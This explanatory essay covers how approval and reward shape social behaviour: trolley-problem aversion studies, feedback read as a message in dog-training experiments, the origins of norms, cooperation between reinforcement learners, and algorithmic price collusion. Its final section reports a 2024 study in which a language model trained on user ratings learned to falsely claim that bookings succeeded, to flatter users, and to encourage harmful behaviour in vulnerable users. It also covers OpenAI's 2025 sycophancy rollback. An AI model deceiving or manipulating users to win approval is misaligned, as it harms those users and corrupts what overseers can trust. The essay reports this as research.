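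Cushman used this to explain a well-known puzzle in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley will kill five people. Many people think it acceptable to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but wrong to push one person in front of it to save the five. Both actions have the same outcome, so suppose a model-based calculation gives each +4, for five lives saved and one lost. Pushing someone, unlike pulling a switch, resembles things people have learned not to do, so its cached value might be −6 and that of pulling the switch −1. The totals are then −2 for pushing and +3 for pulling the switch.

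Cushman and colleagues had tested part of this idea in a 2012 study, *Simulating murder*. They asked volunteers to carry out pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. The volunteers knew that nobody would be hurt, but they showed more narrowing of small blood vessels, a sign of stress, when they performed these acts than when they watched somebody else perform them or made equally strenuous movements that did not look harmful.

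This resembles an outcome-devaluation test, because the act stays the same but its bad outcome is absent. If people were distressed only by the thought of a victim's pain, watching the act should have distressed them about as much as performing it. In 2014, Ryan Miller, Ivar Hannikainen and Cushman added questionnaire evidence that people who disliked the idea of performing a harmless imitation of violence, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, tended to condemn harmful acts more strongly. This aversion predicted their moral judgements better than their distress at other people's suffering did.

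The results support an aversion to the act itself, but not necessarily one learned by trial and error. Presumably none of the volunteers had ever shot anyone and been scolded for it, so they must have acquired the aversion to firing a gun in another way, perhaps by generalising from milder acts or by watching others' reactions. A quick reaction can also reflect knowledge of what leads to what, as in the experiments with piglets, so a fake gun might bring the usual consequences of shooting to mind even when people know it is fake. The studies measured reactions that people already had and did not follow or model the learning that produced them.

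### Feedback as a message

In all these accounts, another person's response is something to get or avoid, but people may also interpret it as a message. The man with the bad back might take his friend's sympathy to mean that she is happy to hear about his health, and so mention it more often.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that people usually learn from praise and blame in this way. One of their examples is Allen, whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. He doesn't care for them at first, but keeps writing them after he graduates and the mentor no longer reads his work. If praise were only a reward, the value of writing this way should fall once the praise stopped.

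They distinguish two things Allen could learn from the praise. He might conclude that clear sentences will help him get something he already wants, such as readers. Or he might adopt the mentor's taste and come to enjoy clear sentences for themselves. Conditioned reinforcement could also explain the second result, if years of praise had given clear writing a value of its own. But that value should fade as he writes more clear sentences without praise, and it would not help him recognise a kind of clarity his mentor had never praised.

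A learner that reads feedback as a message has to infer which behaviour the teacher wants. In the simplest case, it considers each possible target behaviour $\pi^*$ and updates its probability by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{feedback}) \;\propto\; P(\text{feedback} \mid \pi^*)\; P(\pi^*)$$

Suppose a girl thinks it equally likely that her father does or doesn't want her to share her toys. She expects him to praise sharing 90% of the time if he wants it and 20% of the time if he doesn't. After he praises her once, her estimate of the probability that he wants her to share rises from 50% to 82%, and after he praises her again, to 95%. She can learn what he wants in this way whether or not she enjoys the praise.

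Ho and colleagues also point to disappointments with the reward account. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tried to use principles from animal conditioning to explain how children learn to behave, but the field later turned to other explanations. Biologists expected to find many animals rewarding and punishing each other, but found few. Programs that learn by maximising reward often learn the wrong thing when people train them.

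### How to teach a dog to walk in circles

To see the trouble with the programs, suppose an owner wants her dog to follow a path into the house. She gives it a biscuit worth 1 for every step forward and nothing for a step back. The lesson ends when the dog steps through the door, and she gives it a biscuit for that step too.

A dog one step from the door can go in and get 1. Or it can step back, step forward for a biscuit, and repeat this indefinitely. With γ = 0.9, the second plan is worth

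$$0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.9^3 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.81} \approx 4.7$$

A learner that maximises reward will therefore never enter the house, but one that takes each biscuit to mean that its last action was right will go in, because stepping back never earns a biscuit.

The owner can fix this by making each step back subtract as much reward as a step forward adds. Each cycle then gives −1 followed by 0.9, a net loss. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this remedy by proving that extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if each equals the discounted change in some measure of progress, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. This expression has the same form as the change in value within the temporal-difference error.

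In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) investigated which kind of feedback people naturally give. Participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles to follow a path to a house in four steps and keep out of a garden. After each step, the participant chose a response on a scale that ran from a mild shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats.

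In the first experiment, each of 24 dogs took a single step. Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that a reward-maximising dog could exploit by going round in circles. The researchers asked each participant which sequences of feedback they thought a dog would like, for example whether two scoldings followed by two praises would be better than nothing. They took these answers into account when counting the 36, so the result doesn't depend on assuming that praise makes up for scolding.

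Most participants fell into two groups. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as a person sending a message would. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. The second pattern matched neither theory, and it would let a dog collect rewards by walking back and forth.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people because treats and shocks might seem like rewards, while praise and scolding seem like messages. Half of the people could use only physical responses and half only spoken ones. Exploitable feedback was almost equally common in both groups, coming from 36 of the 40 people who used physical responses and 35 of the 40 who used spoken ones.

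In two further experiments, the dog was programmed to improve regardless of what the participants did. Late in each experiment, it walked in a loop through the garden and back to its starting point. After two days of perfect performance, its total reward for the loop averaged +0.67, on a scale where a few treats count as 1. After seven perfect days, the average was +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People therefore do reduce their rewards as a learner improves, which weakens the case that they give no thought to incentives. But they still rewarded correct steps along the path.

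The most direct test used dogs that really learned. The researchers assigned 180 people to teach six kinds of learner. Four kinds maximised reward. Two of these used a version of Q-learning with eligibility traces, which learns from temporal-difference errors, and two used model-based planning. The remaining two kinds used Bayes' rule to infer what the teacher wanted.

| | Learners that maximise reward | Learners that infer what the teacher wants |
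|---|---|---|
| Staying on the path | Generally learned | Generally learned |
| Entering the house | Often failed, and collected rewards on the path instead | Learned by most |
| Effect of a simulated teacher that rewarded only reaching the house by the path and punished wrong steps | Learned the whole task | Learned the whole task |

The last row shows that the reward-maximising dogs could learn the task from suitable feedback, but people did not provide it. Even when a dog kept collecting rewards without going in, people did not cut the rewards for steps along the path. Dogs that planned ahead exploited the feedback more than Q-learning dogs did, yet people rewarded them slightly more. The researchers got similar results with 180 more people when the dogs never moved at random, and again when they showed the learners as preschool children.

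These experiments are about how people teach, so using them to explain how people learn requires a further inference. If parents give similar feedback and their children still learn, then the children are probably not simply maximising praise. This is plausible, but a real child has other rewards that could discourage walking in circles, such as avoiding fatigue or getting dinner in the house. Ho and colleagues left such rewards out and acknowledge that future work needs to include them.

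The two ways of learning are also compatible. A message that an action is right could immediately raise the action's cached value, and a person who reads approval as a message may also enjoy it. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling users of a simulated social network that a program assigns likes at random. Users who took likes as messages should then ignore them immediately, while users for whom likes had a cached value should keep posting to get them, at least for a time.

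### Approval and the origin of norms

Approval and disapproval may also help explain how human groups came to have norms. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* defines a norm minimally, as a standard or rule that describes a regularity in behaviour. Before language, grunts and cries of approval or disapproval could have passed norms from one generation to the next by making some behaviours more common and others rarer.

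Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose models are central to the study of cultural evolution, saw a drawback in learning alone by reinforcement, which is that each individual has to make its own mistakes. Finding out that a mushroom is poisonous by eating it can be fatal, while a scolding teaches the same lesson and causes only some distress.

Disapproval also solves the problem of delayed feedback. If a crop fails, the farmer can't easily tell whether the technique, the seed, the soil or the weather was to blame. An experienced neighbour can object to the technique while the farmer is still planting. A temporal-difference learner then receives an error immediately, rather than months later after many other actions.

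Approval was also worth seeking because it contributed to a good reputation, and early foragers chose partners for hunting, sharing and raising children partly by reputation. Since they moved often and could carry little, a good reputation may have been the most valuable thing a person had.

Both reasons seem to assume what they should explain. Approval is useful to a learner only if the person giving it wants the learner to do well, and reputation matters most in a group that already has norms. To address this, the paper draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of early cooperation, which he dates to about 1.8 million years ago. When a group hunted together, everyone could see who took too much. Weapons made it dangerous for a strong individual to bully the rest. A rule such as "don't take more than your share" could then have emerged from resentment of greed. Parents would have had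 good reason to teach it to their children and little reason to deceive them.

Other members of the group would also have had an interest in how children turned out, and might have disapproved of parents who failed to correct them. *Hypothesis about how social stuff works and arises*, an informal forum post, sketches a social agent with a similar mechanism. The agent first uses temporal-difference learning to learn whose company is rewarding. It then learns what to punish, partly from what others would punish it for failing to punish. The post contains no data, and its author later wrote that it still relied too much on status and hierarchy.

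Researchers disagree about whether this process requires an inherited preference for approval. Laureano Castro and Miguel Toro have long argued that approval and disapproval transmit culture, and, according to the 2023 paper, they seem to assume a special adaptation for this. If children learn to value approval from the care that comes with it, they need not inherit that preference. Castro, Castro-Nogueira and Toro (2024) write in *Teaching and the origin of the normativity* that there is still no consensus on what set the ancestors of humans apart in following norms.

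The 2023 paper proposes a way norms could have begun, but does not claim to show that they did begin this way. Approval can also spread useless or harmful customs, so the account needs selection between groups or practices to explain why beneficial norms lasted. Its advantage over the view that feedback is a message is that learners don't need to know what the other person wants, and the earliest norm-followers may have had little idea of that. A learner that found a growl unpleasant could still have learned to leave the others their share.

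## Cooperation and collusion among learning programs

Researchers can use programs that learn only from their own reward to test how much social behaviour can arise without a social aim. The test is cleaner with programs than with children, because researchers can read every value a program has stored but can't inspect everything a child has learned about sharing.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

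In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied temporal-difference learners in this game. In one version, a player's payoffs were:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −0.2 |
| Defect | 1.5 | 0 |

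A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet both players score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Repeating the game can change the best choice, because each player can respond to what happened in the previous round.

Both learners used a variant of SARSA. The state was the pair of actions from the last round, so each learner stored only eight values, one for each action in each of four states. Its reward was its own payoff. On a small, fixed share of rounds, ε (epsilon), it acted at random. If random actions are rare, three strategies can last when both learners use them:

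- *Always defect.*
- *Grim trigger:* cooperate only if both players cooperated in the last round.
- *Win-stay, lose-shift:* cooperate if both players did the same thing in the last round, and otherwise defect.

Suppose ε is 1% and one of two cooperating learners defects by chance. With win-stay, lose-shift, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. With grim trigger, both keep defecting until both cooperate by chance in the same round, which takes about 40,000 rounds on average. So only win-stay, lose-shift leads to lasting cooperation.

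It also makes defection unprofitable for a patient learner. A defector gets 1.5 and then 0, while a cooperator gets 1 and then 1, and after that both are cooperating again. Defecting therefore loses if 1 + γ is more than 1.5, or γ > 0.5. Random actions make cooperation less reliable and raise the threshold. If $T$ is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ the payoff for cooperating against a defector, the condition is

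$$\gamma > \frac{2(T-1) + \epsilon\,(1-S-T)}{2(1-\epsilon)^2}$$

With the payoffs above, the discount factor must exceed 0.60 if ε is 10% and 0.93 if ε is 30%. At 35%, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

Always defecting remains stable under all these conditions, so the learners could still settle on it. Barfuss and Meylahn first gave them perfect information by averaging each correction over everything that could happen. With a learning rate of 1, at most one in 64 pairs of starting strategies led to win-stay, lose-shift. With learning and exploration rates below 0.1, between 40% and 50% of starting values did.

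Barfuss and Meylahn then let the learners correct their values from limited samples of play, which made the corrections noisy. Over 80% of pairs now reached win-stay, lose-shift. They suggest that noise dislodges learners from the other two strategies more easily than from this one, but have no formal proof. The noise helps only because a second learner is present. A single learner in a fixed environment would do better with more accurate information.

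Cooperation failed when the learners gave too little weight to future rewards or explored too much, and a high learning rate could also reduce it. Learners that updated after every round needed about a million rounds to learn to cooperate, and those that first collected a few thousand rounds of experience needed about 100,000. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection, depending on the learning rate and discount factor.

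### Two sellers that learn to charge more

Economists call cooperation between competing sellers collusion when it comes at their customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether collusion could arise between two Q-learning programs.

Each program sold one product, which cost 1 to make. In every period, both programs chose from the same 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 225 states and each program stored 3,375 values. Each program's reward was its own profit. The programs did not communicate, and they started with no information about how customers would respond.

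The share of customers who bought from seller $i$ at price $p_i$ was

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

This has the same form as the softmax rule, with the 1 standing for the option of buying nothing. Profit is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. The table gives the profits for three pairs of prices.

| Situation | First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
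|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Monopoly prices | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| First seller undercuts | 1.65 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.195 |

At the competitive price, neither seller can earn more in a single period by changing its own price. The monopoly price maximizes the sellers' joint profit, but each would gain immediately by undercutting the other, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

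Calvano and colleagues measured how far average profit $\bar\pi$ had risen from the competitive level $\pi^N$ towards the monopoly level $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

At first the programs chose prices entirely at random, then did so less and less often. A run ended once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. In the combination the researchers studied most closely, the gain was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 per period. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and to 56% with four.

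The gain depended on how much weight the programs gave to future profits, and it fell to 16% when the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35. The gain was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not respond to a price cut. These results suggested that the programs had learned to deter undercutting, and the researchers tested this directly.

After learning had ended, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period and then let it return to its learned policy. In runs where both sellers had settled on 1.78, the other seller then dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices climbed back afterwards, usually within five to seven periods. Economists describe this as punishment followed by forgiveness, though the words refer only to the pattern of prices. In over 95% of cases, the seller that made the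 cut lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the high prices were genuine collusion. They also noticed that after a small forced price cut, both sellers' prices fell below the forced price before recovering. They thought a system drifting back to rest would not do this. But a table with a separate entry for every state need not change smoothly from one state to the next, so the drop is weak evidence of punishment.

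### Punishment or unfinished exploration?

High prices can also persist without any threat of retaliation, because the programs have stopped trying other prices. Suppose two sellers ignore the future and store one value for each price. In one period both happen to charge 1.65, and each earns 0.289. Later both charge 1.925, and each earns 0.337. If random choices now end, neither will try 1.65 again, although the first to do so would earn 0.412.

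Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found evidence for this explanation in a simulated market where programs traded a storable good, with an application to batteries. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and the researchers argued that imperfect exploration could be the cause rather than sophisticated strategy. They also showed that a regulator might prevent such results by intervening while the programs learn.

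In a 2022 working paper, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how Q-learning works and saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive strategies only on timescales that don't matter to the firm. In Calvano's simulations, this took 850,000 periods in a typical setting. With a discount factor of 0.95, profit only 100 periods away counts for 0.6% of its full value, so a firm that discounts at this rate would not choose the program for its eventual success.

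Calvano's group accepted that both explanations can be true of different programs. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) report that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible, and they trace the difference between genuine and spurious collusion to how the programs explore. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers keep prices high without punishment, and others under which they use a grim trigger.

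Neither high prices nor a single forced price cut is enough to show whether the sellers really deter undercutting or simply stopped exploring too early. Researchers can test this by checking whether a seller could earn more with a different plan against the policy its partner has learned. No such plan should exist if the sellers deter undercutting, but if exploration ended too early, there should be a better plan that neither seller has tried.

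### Testing the sellers after learning has stopped

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in Calvano's market and then stopped all learning and random choice. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, the average price was 0.67. If both sellers charge the same price, that corresponds to a profit gain of about 87%, so the original result held up.

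| Test | Expected if sellers have learned to deter price cuts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for one period | The cut loses money | It lost money in 92% of pairs |
| Force one seller to raise its price for one period | No clear expectation, since a rule may punish any change | The other seller's price fell in 94% of pairs |
| Pair each seller with one from another run | High prices survive if each seller has its own collusive strategy | The price score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 |
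| Pair each seller with a program that charges a high price until undercut, then competes forever | The seller keeps its price high | 77% undercut it within four periods |
| Calculate the best possible plan against the original partner | No plan earns more | The best plan earned 17.5% more on average |

The last row is the strongest evidence against deterrence. A one-period cut fails because the seller then returns to its old policy, but a seller following the best plan can move away from the usual prices and not return to them. Only one of the 1,024 pairs had both sellers already doing as well as they could against each other.

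This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that in about half of their runs neither seller could gain by changing its behaviour, and that the average possible gain was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think Calvano's group checked changes to one price at a time, holding the seller's later behaviour fixed. The 2020 paper describes solving a system of linear equations, which fits this reading, because the equations would be nonlinear if the seller could also choose its best later prices.

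The tests with new partners are narrower evidence, because a seller that has learned to respond to one partner may not respond to the same behaviour in another, even if the original pair did deter each other. Calvano and colleagues had already found that new pairings cut the profit gain from 85% to about 20%. The sellers kept learning during that test, and the gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

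The return to high prices also has a simpler explanation than forgiveness. In 89% of pairs, all 225 states eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices, so the sellers would have returned there after any disturbance. Even sellers with random numbers in their tables returned 70% of the time, though more slowly. Calvano's group had found this feature in 92% of their runs and took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation.

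In the new study, the researchers trained most pairs for a fixed two million periods, with regular restarts, which could have left learning incomplete. When they retrained five pairs under Calvano's stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise figure, but the result makes it unlikely that the training method alone explains the gap.

Comparing the sellers with learners in the prisoner's dilemma shows why exploration matters. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners had eight values each and never stopped taking random actions, so they kept testing every action in every state. When they settled on win-stay, lose-shift, defection was in fact unprofitable. The sellers had 3,375 values each and gradually stopped exploring, so most of their responses to unusual prices were poorly tested.

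### Faster programs and real markets

Later programs learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used an actor-critic method that can choose any price, not just one of 15. The method could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about five weeks if prices changed every minute. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent. These results are better evidence of punishment than high prices alone, but a one-period test can miss a profitable longer plan, as it did with the Q-learning sellers.

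Better programs could also make collusion harder. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov simulated more sophisticated programs that took advantage of seemingly collusive ones. If firms can buy such programs, sellers that keep prices high only because they have stopped exploring should lose money to the firms that use them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) disputes the related assumption that a program that reaches high prices without threats must be a poor one.

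It is unclear how closely these programs resemble the ones firms use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of the research uses Q-learning, without evidence that the method is common in real pricing. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) adds that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market, so a firm would have to train it beforehand. Such training is less useful for collusion than for chess, because a strategy learned with one partner may fail with another.

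Field studies can measure prices, but usually not what the programs have learned. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews the main results. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not after only one did. This would be expected under collusion, and is harder to explain if the software only helps each station judge demand. A 2022 study of Amazon found repricing patterns consistent with collusion. Another study found that prices rise for all sellers when some can change prices faster than others. That can happen without collusion, so higher prices after firms adopt software don't by themselves show that programs have learned to cooperate.

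### Does collusion need an agreement?

The Q-learning sellers store only an estimate of the profit from each price in each state. Their tables don't represent agreements, threats or the other seller's wishes, so the sellers lack explicit intent even if they learn to punish.

Competition law generally prohibits agreements to keep prices high, not high prices themselves. The main US law, section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A firm that watches its rival's prices and independently decides not to undercut them does not violate section 1. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement, but it still allows firms to adapt independently to their rivals.

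The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee under the firm's control, so the firm is liable for illegal pricing that the algorithm carries out. In 2024, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission told a court that competitors can break the law by agreeing to use the same pricing algorithm, even if they never communicate directly. Neither position covers two firms that independently buy programs that learn to keep prices high, because the firms have not agreed on anything and the programs cannot knowingly cooperate.

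A manager might choose a program because it is likely to avoid price wars. The manager would then intend high prices, although the program does not, but one firm's intention is not an agreement with another firm. Evidence that the programs punish price cuts wouldn't establish the agreement that the law requires either. It would show that their behaviour has the same effect as an agreement between people, which is a reason to consider changing the law.

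The cause of the high prices also affects which remedies would work. Calvano and colleagues suggested that authorities could demand a firm's program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. If the test showed that the program really does deter price cuts by punishing them, a ban on such programs might help. If the high prices depend on one particular pairing of programs, replacing or retraining one of them might disrupt the prices, at least until the programs learn to coordinate again. Customers pay the higher price in either case, so some economists would rather judge the prices than the strategies behind them.

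### Programs trained on users' approval

A language model trained on approval can also develop unintended social behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their method made well-rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, but unlike temporal-difference learning, it did not involve learning to predict future reward. The experiment is therefore evidence about learning from approval but not about bootstrapping.

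In one task, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

The researchers then changed the second task so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. It had no instruction to look for vulnerable people, but distinguishing them from other users earned it better ratings, much as the man with the bad back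 came to complain mostly when his sympathetic friend was there.

This was difficult to prevent. Adding examples of safe behaviour had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and discouraged users from booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, partly because the model behaved well with most people.

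When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes wrote of manipulating users for their own benefit. This doesn't establish intent, because a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it. Their users were simulated, so the experiment shows what such ratings can teach a model but not how often real people give them.

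A milder problem appeared with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and thought that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI reported flattery of users in general, not manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.
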